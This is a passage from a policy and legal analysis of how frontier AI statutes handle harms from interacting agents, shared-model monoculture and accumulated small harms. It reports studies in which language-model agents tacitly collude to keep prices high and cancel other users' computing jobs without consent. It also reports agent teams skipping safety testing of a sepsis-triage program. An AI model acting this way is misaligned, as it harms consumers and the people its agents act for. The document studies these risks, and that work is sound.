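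The exclusions are broader than secrecy requires. SB 53 already allows redactions for national security and keeps the most sensitive reports out of public records. Lawmakers could have kept military risks in the definition of catastrophic risk and sent the sensitive parts of any assessment to people with clearances. Instead, a developer can skip the assessment, so a congressional committee or inspector general may have no document to request.

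The argument from separate oversight is also weakest when a leader misuses AI on purpose. The president appoints the secretary who can rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons, and can try to dismiss the inspectors general who would investigate. If company insiders misused AI, an independent government could at least act against them. If the government misuses it, the remaining checks are Congress, the courts, and soldiers or officials who refuse to take part. Such refusals matter less as AI does more of the work of soldiers and officials.

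The federal exclusion is therefore too broad, although narrowing it would achieve less than its critics might hope. A state could require developers to assess what happens when a model fails in military use, and this would not dictate how the army fights. It would be much harder for a state to regulate a president's deliberate use of AI.

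## Harm from several developers' systems interacting

AI systems that several companies built separately can cause harm when they interact, even if nobody intends it and every model works as its developer described. Frontier statutes deal badly with this because each duty falls on one developer and concerns that developer's own models.

A simulated stock market shows how a combined system can fail even when every developer meets its duties. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) let AI trading agents react to a false news report. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents and in 92% of runs with 200. These figures are for a DeepSeek model, and models from OpenAI and Google gave similar results.

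Two developers might each have customers running a total of 100 agents in the same market. Each developer tests its own model, sees a crash in one run out of fifty, and truthfully reports that the risk is small. But the market has 200 agents. The main simulations used one model at a time, so nobody has shown that a mixed market would behave this way. It probably would, since all three models tended to sell everything on the news.

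### Three ways to fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) criticizes companies for developing and testing AI systems in isolation, and divides the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Either rule works if all drivers follow it, but the two copies together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2.

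In a conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In the GovSim benchmark, for example, language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, and margins rose by 28% in places where two competing stations had both adopted it. Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that margins did not rise where only one of the two had. An inspector who examined one station's software on its own could easily have missed the problem.

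### Language models that keep prices high

The German software was much simpler than a language model. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating, and could communicate only through their prices. Under each of two versions of the instructions, the agents set prices above the competitive level. Under the version that stressed profit more, the firms earned almost as much as a monopolist owning both would.

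The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers restarted the simulation from an earlier point and added a sentence about avoiding price wars to an agent's notes, the agent set higher prices. Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents charged an average of 1.79 for a product that cost 1.00 to make, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

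Lee tested mixtures of models from different developers. Four firms competed for 200 rounds, each using the cheapest current model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Lee ran each mixture 20 times. In the table, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Models in the market | Profit level | Average price |
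|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT agents' low earnings came from prices that drifted too high for many customers, rather than from competition. Claude kept prices high against copies of itself, higher still alongside Gemini, and much lower alongside DeepSeek. Anthropic could not have predicted these differences by testing Claude only against Claude. The effects of mixing models are less certain than the differences between models, because no mixing effect stays statistically significant after a correction for the number of mixtures tested.

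Lee also found that the model that raised prices did not earn the most. Gemini's price was the highest at the start and at the end. Its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers, so DeepSeek and Claude earned more. A court would therefore penalise a different company depending on whether it blamed the one whose model led prices up or the one whose model earned the most.

The state laws don't cover any of this. Even if overcharging cost customers more than $1 billion, the loss would come from thousands of separate sales, which are hardly a single incident, and charging a high price isn't theft. Antitrust law is the more natural remedy, but it generally requires an agreement between the sellers. Fish and colleagues point out that merchants could all act in good faith and still end up with collusive prices.

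### Agents that work for different people

Agents also interfere with each other even when nobody wants them to compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several people shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a group booking. It compared one agent acting for everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent.

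In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Larger teams also left more of the work undone. As GPT-5.6 Sol teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

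GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Each team used only one model, but if the two kinds of agent shared a budget, the Opus 5 agents' users would probably lose out.

Even agents with a common goal can neglect safety. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. A single Claude Mythos Preview agent wrote a program that caught a share of cases 59 percentage points higher than the one written by a manager and eight coders running on the same model. On a news recommender task, the gap was only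 3 points, so neither gap could have been predicted from the other.

Agents in sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models tested, these behaviours explained 84% of the gap. The most reliable solution was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification. A company can do this with its own agents, but agents from rival companies usually have no common manager who could appoint a safety lead.

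### How far the experiments carry over

These experiments show how interactions can go wrong, but they give little evidence of how often they will. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real complications. In a real market, human staff might notice strange prices, and new competitors might undercut them. Lee used cheap models at their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger ones could behave quite differently. On the other hand, real agents can often send each other messages, and Fish and colleagues mention a test by Andon Labs in which models used such channels to collude.

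Some of the failures also look easy to fix. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. But somebody first has to notice the problem and be able to instruct all the agents.

Only Lee's experiment and the petrol stations come close to the situation this section covers, because they involve independent businesses and systems that different companies may have built. Both concern prices, so there is much less evidence for catastrophic harm.

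### A flash crash with three developers

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, a large automated sell order hit the American stock market when investors were already nervous. Other trading programs also sold, and many buyers withdrew. Prices fell about 9%, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion in market value, then recovered within the hour.

Wang and Saxena measured how three current models might behave on such a day. DeepSeek's model usually sold after a sharp fall if its position was already losing money. Google's often bought after a fall if it had just entered the market, but sometimes sold once it was losing money. OpenAI's ignored price changes but usually sold on bad news. In a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, while OpenAI's agents made no difference.

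Suppose thousands of investors use agents with roughly these habits, built on frontier models from three developers. A pension fund sells a large block of shares. The first developer's agents sell because they are losing money. Their sales push prices down far enough that the second developer's agents, which had been buying, start losing money and sell too. News sites wrongly blame an accounting scandal, and the third developer's agents sell on the news. Prices fall 15% in twenty minutes and then mostly recover. Investors whose agents sold near the bottom are $4 billion worse off, although every agent was following an instruction to protect its user's savings.

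A crash caused by interacting trading models meets the first few parts of the state definition fairly easily. The developers deployed the models, though some trading models may fall below the computing threshold. One crash probably counts as one incident. The general danger was foreseeable, since the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

The $4 billion is a bigger problem because SB 53, in AGORA's text, excludes any "loss of value of equity". An investor whose agent sold her shares lost actual money, but her loss is still just the difference between two share prices, which the legislature seems to have meant to exclude. She would have a better argument if she had held bonds, or futures like the ones in which the 2010 crash began, because these aren't equity. A crash that cost bondholders more than $1 billion might therefore meet the harm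 requirement.

The exclusion is understandable because share prices can move by billions on a rumour. Without the exclusion, a minor cyberattack on a large company might count as a catastrophe.

No model in this case does anything on the list of conduct either. The agents don't help with a weapon or attack a computer, and selling shares at the market price is not a listed crime. The closest listed crime is theft, which SB 53 defines to include "theft by false pretense". That might cover an agent that places fake orders to mislead other traders, but these agents place real ones. They also don't evade anyone's control, though an agent that kept trading after its user told it to stop arguably would.

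The list is a more serious obstacle than the equity exclusion because it applies even when people die. Agents from several developers might manage electricity use in large buildings, react to each other's changes and cause a blackout that kills 60 people. The harm would be large enough, but the agents would have done nothing on the list.

### Whose contribution was material?

A frontier developer's own conduct must also "materially contribute" to the harm, so the state would have to prove this separately against each of the three developers.

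In the simulation of the false news report, the market crashed in every run with 300 agents, in about 92% of runs with 200, and almost never with 100. If three developers each supplied 100 of the 300 agents, each could truthfully say that its agents are nearly harmless by themselves and that the crash would probably have happened without them.

But a contribution can be material without being decisive. California negligence law requires that a defendant's conduct be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. A court that read SB 53 similarly could find that all three developers contributed materially. California's instruction to construe the act liberally would support that reading. The exclusion for harm in combination with "other software" probably wouldn't change the result, even if a rival's model counts as other software.

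This judgment is harder to make in advance, when a developer decides which risks belong in its framework. The developer may not know how many agents its rivals' customers run or how those agents behave, so it can easily conclude that its own share is too small to matter.

Financial law already covers much of what the frontier statutes don't. After 2010, American regulators introduced trading pauses for individual stocks and required brokers to put automatic limits on customers' orders. There is a good case that market regulators should deal with market crashes. But those rules may need updating, since none of Wang and Saxena's 300 runs with false news triggered the usual pause for large stocks. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model did remove the agents' effect. None of the seven academic trading systems with published code enforced a loss or position limit of this kind.

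### Testing against rivals' models

The EU's definition of systemic risk has no equity exclusion and no list of conduct, so the crash could fit it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also names collusion, conflict and interaction with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. But a provider can decide that the risk isn't systemic, and it would have a reasonable argument. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and Lee obtained high prices with some of the cheapest models on sale.

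Lack of access is a weak reason for a provider not to test its model against rivals' released models, since anyone can pay to use them. Lee's single-author experiment used 176,000 calls to four companies' models. The Code mentions analysing the capabilities of other models on the market as one way to gather information. Providers must also take into account relevant information about similar models, including incidents and near misses.

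Testing how different developers' models interact is hard, partly because a provider can't buy access to a rival's unreleased model and doesn't know what instructions the rival's customers will write. Fish and colleagues showed that a few words of instruction can change prices substantially. There are also too many combinations to test them all. Four models can fill four places in a market in 35 ways, of which Lee tested 11, and ten models can fill ten places in 92,378 ways.

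A provider would have to choose a sample of models. It could start with the most widely used rival models and add versions of its own model trained to be unusually aggressive or timid. It should also test large groups of agents. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) recommends this after a one-sentence warning led 50 GPT agents to crowd onto the same road.

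### Remedies for a shared problem

Developers could test their unreleased models together. The Code encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and to agree to exchange information about risks, but only as other EU law, including competition law, allows. Rivals who discuss what their next models can do, and perhaps agree to delay one, could look like a cartel. A government institute would reduce that risk if it ran the tests and told each company only what it needs to fix. American law treats registered joint research ventures more leniently, though this would not excuse an agreement on prices or release dates.

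Sharing incident data would cost less. Under SB 53, a developer reports incidents involving its own models. California's emergency office may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the act doesn't mention sharing them with other developers, and the office will anonymise its yearly summary. Two companies whose agents keep clashing might therefore each know only their own side of the problem. A shared database of near misses would help, but the law would first have to require reports of them. The crash in the example is not a critical safety incident, so nobody has to report it to the emergency office.

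Joint liability would let a victim recover the whole loss from any responsible developer, which would then have to collect the others' shares. This would give developers a strong reason to test their models against each other's. But a careful company might have to pay a careless rival's share, and the victim would still have to show that each defendant bore some responsibility. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so joint liability would help victims of the blackout more than investors in the crash.

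Duties on the platforms where agents interact look more promising. A stock exchange, online marketplace or booking system can see what all the agents are doing and set rules for them without access to anyone's model. When Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from completing a group order or booking until they had read their messages, the agents respected the request at issue in 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested pairs of models from the same company and from different companies. According to Lee's summary, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the models not to collude did not.

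The frontier statutes impose no duties on platforms as such. Those duties fit better in the laws that already govern exchanges, power grids and marketplaces. But not every place where agents meet has an operator. OpenAI's agents organised the Hugging Face attack through an internal service that nobody had meant to be a meeting place, and agents from different companies could find a similar place on the open internet. For these cases, a state could at least require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they test their models alongside other companies' models.

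## One model failing across many organisations

A model can also cause widespread harm without interacting with other models, if enough organisations rely on it and it fails for all of them at once. Researchers call this dependence a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system to schedule staff and order medicines, and each system fails on one day in a hundred. The table compares ten separate systems, which fail independently, with a single model that all ten hospitals share.

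| | Ten separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital failures per year, on average | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Days per year when at least one hospital fails | 35 | 3.65 |
| Chance that all ten fail on a given day | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 100 |

When one hospital fails, the other nine can take its patients, but none can if all ten fail together. A shared model therefore does more harm on average than separate models that fail equally often. If the damage from each hospital's failure didn't depend on the others, the average harm would be equal, and the shared model would give the region more days without a failure.

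Even if only a tenth of each hospital's failures had a common cause, all ten hospitals would fail together about once every thousand days.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Monoculture, where many organisations use the same algorithm, can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or an algorithm available to both. The two firms' staff are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

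If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire usually has to take the runner-up from a list that may be wrong. Its own ranking would give it a second opinion. The proof assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than that list's second choice, which makes a second opinion valuable. It also assumes that a firm does better when the rival that hires before it uses a less accurate ranking.

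Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that each firm would adopt regardless of what the other did, even though both would hire better people on average if they kept relying on their staff to choose. A firm that adopts the algorithm gains partly at its rival's expense. Once both use it, neither has an advantage, and they no longer judge candidates independently.

The loss can be small, about 4% in one example with three candidates. It disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. The theorem gives a reason to doubt that competition will always prevent monoculture, but it doesn't show that monoculture leads to disaster.

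### Different models, same mistakes

Organisations might try to avoid a monoculture by choosing different models, but this only helps if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

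These baselines probably overstate the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose them too. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models. The paper measured how far two models' agreement exceeded what chance would produce between independent models of the same accuracy, and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It compared only models from different developers. Harder questions did not seem to explain much of the trend.

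More recent models show the pattern strongly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a group of n models is worth by dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation. By that formula, the three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

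If two hospitals used different models with that correlation, and each model erred in 1% of cases, then each model would also be wrong in 56% of the cases the other got wrong. Choosing between two responses is very different from practising medicine, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Some of the 8% of "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key, which would make three good models look wrong together when they had all answered correctly.

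Other evidence on whether different models make the same errors is mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although most of the other models in the study went wrong on the same tasks.

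All these studies measure whether models give the same wrong answer to the same question, not whether they stop working on the same day. Simultaneous outages are much less likely when the models come from different companies, unless those companies depend on the same cloud provider.

### How many organisations share a model

Businesses buy most of their AI from a few developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a survey of 100 executives at large companies. Among these companies, 78% used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of the spending. The venture capital firm that ran the survey has invested in OpenAI.

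AI companies' market shares vary with the kind of work. Of 162 businesses that named their main platform for running AI agents in August 2026, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic, according to Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Coding is more concentrated. Two companies have 70% of that market, according to Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*.

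None of these figures measures how many organisations would be in trouble if a particular model failed. A company where staff use a chatbot to draft emails counts the same as one that uses a model to run its warehouses. The first survey implies that at least 22% of the companies used both OpenAI and Anthropic, so some may have a fallback if one provider's models fail.

### The CrowdStrike outage

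A failure in ordinary software has already shut down hospitals and airlines at the same time, though no frontier model has yet failed on that scale. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It made CrowdStrike's software try to read a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20, and the computers crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart normally, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4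 billion in total. Health care companies lost the most, about $1.9 billion.

Thousands of organisations had installed the same CrowdStrike product, and the company sent the update to all of them without trying it on a small group first. No one had attacked CrowdStrike, and its software wasn't pursuing a goal of its own.

### A faulty update under the state definition

Suppose a large frontier developer updates a model that 3,000 hospitals, airlines and banks use. The new version still follows instructions, but it sometimes swaps the day and the month in dates. Planes are left without crews, payments arrive on the wrong date and hospitals cancel operations. The developer restores the old version the next morning. Nobody is hurt, but lost sales, refunds and overtime have cost the customers $5 billion.

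The risk comes from the developer's deployment of a frontier model, and it would be hard to call that risk unforeseeable after the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. One bad update would probably also count as a single incident.

It is more doubtful that the $5 billion would count, because the law covers only "damage to, or loss of, property". Courts often treat lost sales and extra wages as purely economic losses, separate from property damage. A developer would argue that the airlines still own their planes and the banks still have their data. But there is a decent argument that the losses do count, since the law includes intangible property and a company that pays refunds has lost that money. The law also excludes equity losses, which would have been less necessary if financial losses never counted.

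Even if a court accepted all $5 billion, the model would have done nothing on the list of conduct. A model that stopped answering would be even harder to fit into the list.

Deaths would meet the harm requirement, but the model's conduct might still not qualify. If the update had confused milligrams with micrograms and 60 patients had died of overdoses, the closest listed crime would be murder. In California, murder generally requires at least a conscious disregard for life, which a mix-up of units doesn't show. A human who carelessly made the same mistake might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, but that crime isn't listed.

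The best argument that these accidents are covered is that a malfunctioning model has evaded its user's control, because the hospital did not want it to order the wrong dose. The findings in California's act give this some support, since they mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". But the only malfunction they name is loss of control, and "evading" is an odd word for a model confusing two units. Counting every serious mistake as evasion would also make the rest of the list almost redundant.

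A developer can therefore write a complete SB 53 framework without considering what would happen if an update failed everywhere. The developer might have to report the overdoses afterwards if the state counted them as a "loss of control" that caused death, but that reading would be strained for the same reason.

Other laws would cover part of this accident. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some medical software, and customers can sue. Delta sued CrowdStrike, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass go ahead. But software contracts often limit how much a customer can recover, sometimes to roughly the amount the customer paid. Lawsuits also give developers only an indirect reason to test updates carefully.

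### Does "reach" cover it?

The EU's definition of systemic risk mentions reach, and seems to have been written with monoculture in mind. Reach also helps determine which models the rules cover. When the Commission considers whether to designate a model below the computing threshold, Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

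The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supports this reading. It lists "lack of performance reliability" and the number of business users as possible sources of systemic risk. It also calls for providers to consider whether a risk grows with a model's reach, develops quickly or sets off chain reactions. The faulty update fits all of these.

The obstacle is again that the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A provider could point out that any simple program can confuse dates, as CrowdStrike's crash suggests. One reply is that hospitals give a model this much responsibility only because it is so capable, so the danger would not exist without those capabilities. This reply is stronger for overdoses caused by a complicated medical judgement than for those caused by a simple mistake with dates. The EU rules probably cover the more serious versions of this scenario,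 but a provider could reasonably argue otherwise.

The reporting rules have a gap too. An outage that grounds planes for a day may not count as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the provider might not have to report it unless somebody died.

Even a provider that took the risk seriously would study only part of it. The Code's safety chapter applies to models and their providers, so it doesn't require a hospital to keep a second model or a paper procedure as a backup.

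### Is one model easier to fix?

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm might make discrimination and other problems easier to find, because the results depend on one ranking instead of many interacting ones. A single system can also combine several algorithms, and in their hiring simulations such a combination did better than separate algorithms. A company also has a reason to look beyond its rivals' shared algorithm if it can profit from knowing something that algorithm misses. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

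These are good arguments about hiring, where jobs are limited and each person can take only one. If every firm prefers the same candidate, all but one must hire someone else, which limits the damage from a bad ranking. Nothing similar limits how many patients can get the same wrong dose. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, and their objections to monoculture don't include sudden failure.

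In an outage, though, it helps to have only one model to repair. Most customers use a frontier model on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, so restoring the previous version can help them all within minutes. CrowdStrike's customers had to wait for technicians because the fault was on their own machines.

Quiet mistakes are harder to fix because somebody has to notice them first, and people often notice a mistake when two sources disagree. If a pharmacy checks a hospital's prescription with the same model, it may well approve the same wrong dose. Hossain and colleagues found that a more varied group of models helps. Adding five small open models to six frontier models made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

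A shared model may also be much more reliable than the systems it replaces. If it failed one day in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the ten hospitals would have a tenth as many failures, but every two or three years they would all fail together. That would be a good exchange only if they had kept the staff who knew how to work on paper for a day. Laws should require backups and gradual updates, which keep most of the benefit, rather than ban sharing outright.

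### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators have dealt with shared dependence more directly. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to consider whether a new contract would make them too dependent on one company. For critical services, they also need a plan for leaving the supplier.

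European supervisors also designate some suppliers as critical. They consider how much disruption a supplier's failure would cause, how many important firms rely on it and how easily those firms could switch. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was primarily an AI developer, though a bank that gets its model through one of those clouds may have some indirect protection.

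The supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. If it refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses. They can't force it to follow their recommendations, but as a last resort national authorities can make banks stop using the service.

Britain has a similar system, in which the Treasury designates critical suppliers to the financial sector. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act has long let federal regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Outside finance, the EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals and other essential organisations to manage security risks from their suppliers, but it doesn't put those suppliers under a DORA-style overseer.

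DORA's test suits the problem of monoculture better than any definition in the frontier statutes, because a supplier can qualify even if its product is unremarkable and does exactly what customers ask. A state could apply the same test to AI developers whose models run hospitals or power grids, and require those developers to release updates in stages and keep the previous version available. It would first have to find out who depends on which model, and the transparency reports under SB 53 don't have to include how many hospitals use a model.

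## Many harms that each stay below the threshold

The state laws count only harm "arising from a single incident". A faulty update that hits 3,000 companies overnight is one event, but much of the harm that people already blame on AI reaches one victim at a time, over months or years.

The table shows how this affects the totals. In every row, we assume that a frontier model acts without human supervision and does something on the laws' list of conduct.

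| What happens | Total harm | Catastrophic under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| One attack kills 60 people | 60 deaths | Yes |
| A hundred unrelated attacks seriously injure 40 people each | 4,000 injuries | No |
| One theft takes $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| 100,000 unrelated frauds take $50,000 each | $5 billion | No |

### A missing comma

The "No" in the second row depends on reading "single incident" as applying to deaths and injuries as well as property damage. The grammar leaves some doubt about that reading, and California has an old rule for interpreting such wording.

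In *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), a deputy sheriff who had lost his detective post and 5% of his pay asked the Supreme Court of California for a hearing on those penalties. Under the statute, officers could have a hearing for any penalty on a list that ended with "transfer for purposes of punishment". The county argued that the last four words applied to the whole list. The court disagreed, because a qualifying phrase normally applies only to the words just before it. A comma before the phrase would have been evidence that it also applied to the earlier items, but the statute had none.

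SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts have no comma before "arising", so under the ordinary rule 51 deaths would count however many incidents caused them. Two law firms add the comma when they paraphrase the definition, Goodwin in writing about California and Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the court's test, that comma favours the stricter reading.

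The rule has two exceptions, and both probably apply. The first covers a phrase that fits the earlier words equally well, and a single incident can cause deaths as easily as property loss. The second covers cases where the sense of the whole act requires the phrase to apply more widely, as it does here, because the looser reading would also separate deaths from the list of conduct. A court is more likely to adopt the stricter reading, but a lawyer could credibly argue for the looser one.

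### When several events are one incident

Insurance lawyers have argued for decades about whether several losses count as one, because policies often set limits and deductibles per "occurrence". After September 11, 2001, juries had to decide whether the destruction of the World Trade Center was one occurrence or two, and they reached different answers for different insurers. American courts usually count occurrences by cause rather than by injury. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a California appeals court accepted that hundreds of thefts of diesel fuel could be one occurrence if they were part of one organised scheme.

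By analogy with insurance cases, a hundred attacks by criminals who don't know each other look like separate incidents, even if they all exploit the same weakness in the same model. They would look like a single incident if one runaway agent carried them all out as part of one plan. The analogy is only rough, because insurance cases depend on the wording of each policy.

SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally would help with the first of these cases. Such clauses are common. Micheli (2022), in *Liberally Construing California Statutes*, counted more than 250 California statutes that have one. But a California appeals court wrote in *People v. Eckard* (2011), as quoted by the legal research service Alexi, that liberal interpretation "may not accomplish an end outside the terms of the statute". A judge could treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but adding up unrelated frauds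 would leave the word "single" with no meaning. New York's act has no such clause, but according to the New York State Senate's text, it lets the state's new AI office make rules to implement it, so the office could try to define the phrase.

A better argument for covering the hundred attacks is that the laws define a *risk*, so a developer has to look ahead. If attacks of some kind injure 40 people on average, some will injure more. Even if the number of victims varied only by chance (a Poisson distribution), about one attack in twenty would injure more than 50, and a hundred attacks would almost certainly include at least one that did. A developer that has seen that many attacks can hardly call a larger one unforeseeable, so its framework should address the risk. This argument doesn't extend to harms that come in much smaller units, such as suicides or ordinary frauds.

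### Weakening a society before the shock

Small harms might also matter because they weaken a society's ability to cope. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. A *decisive* risk is the risk of one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that spread between connected systems and make each other worse. These disruptions gradually erode institutions' ability to correct problems, until a fairly modest shock causes a collapse.

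Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The state laws would cover the cyberattack at the end of this scenario but almost nothing before it. An attack on that scale would easily exceed the harm threshold, and it would count if no human meaningfully supervised the model. A developer could assess that attack thoroughly without considering why the society it hit was so fragile.

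In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash. While they could still borrow from one another, individual bank failures did little damage and prompted no stricter rules, so there was little warning before the system failed. Central banks now run stress tests to find such weaknesses earlier.

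She also describes a problem with any rule that requires caution above some level of harm. Each decision to deploy another AI system adds very little risk and has an obvious benefit, so it never triggers the rule when judged alone, though all the decisions together might. The single-incident requirement makes this case-by-case judgment part of the law.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her theory. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic also supports the objection. The second is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting harms. She answers that this complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. As she acknowledges, researchers still have to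 work out which warning signs would show that a threshold was near, and the theory is hard to test until they do.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people notice what is happening, organise, protest and change the rules. The objection is strong but slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram allows for partial recoveries and who describes self-correction as weakening rather than absent. But Jedlička also thinks the backlash against AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

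Small harms could plausibly make a society fragile as they accumulate, but there is little evidence so far that they will cause it to collapse. Some of these harms can already be measured.

### Fraud and hacking

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 22,000 complaints involving AI, with reported losses of nearly $900 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Losses from all internet crime were about $21 billion. The FBI usually publishes each year's figures the following spring, so there is no comparable total for 2026 yet.

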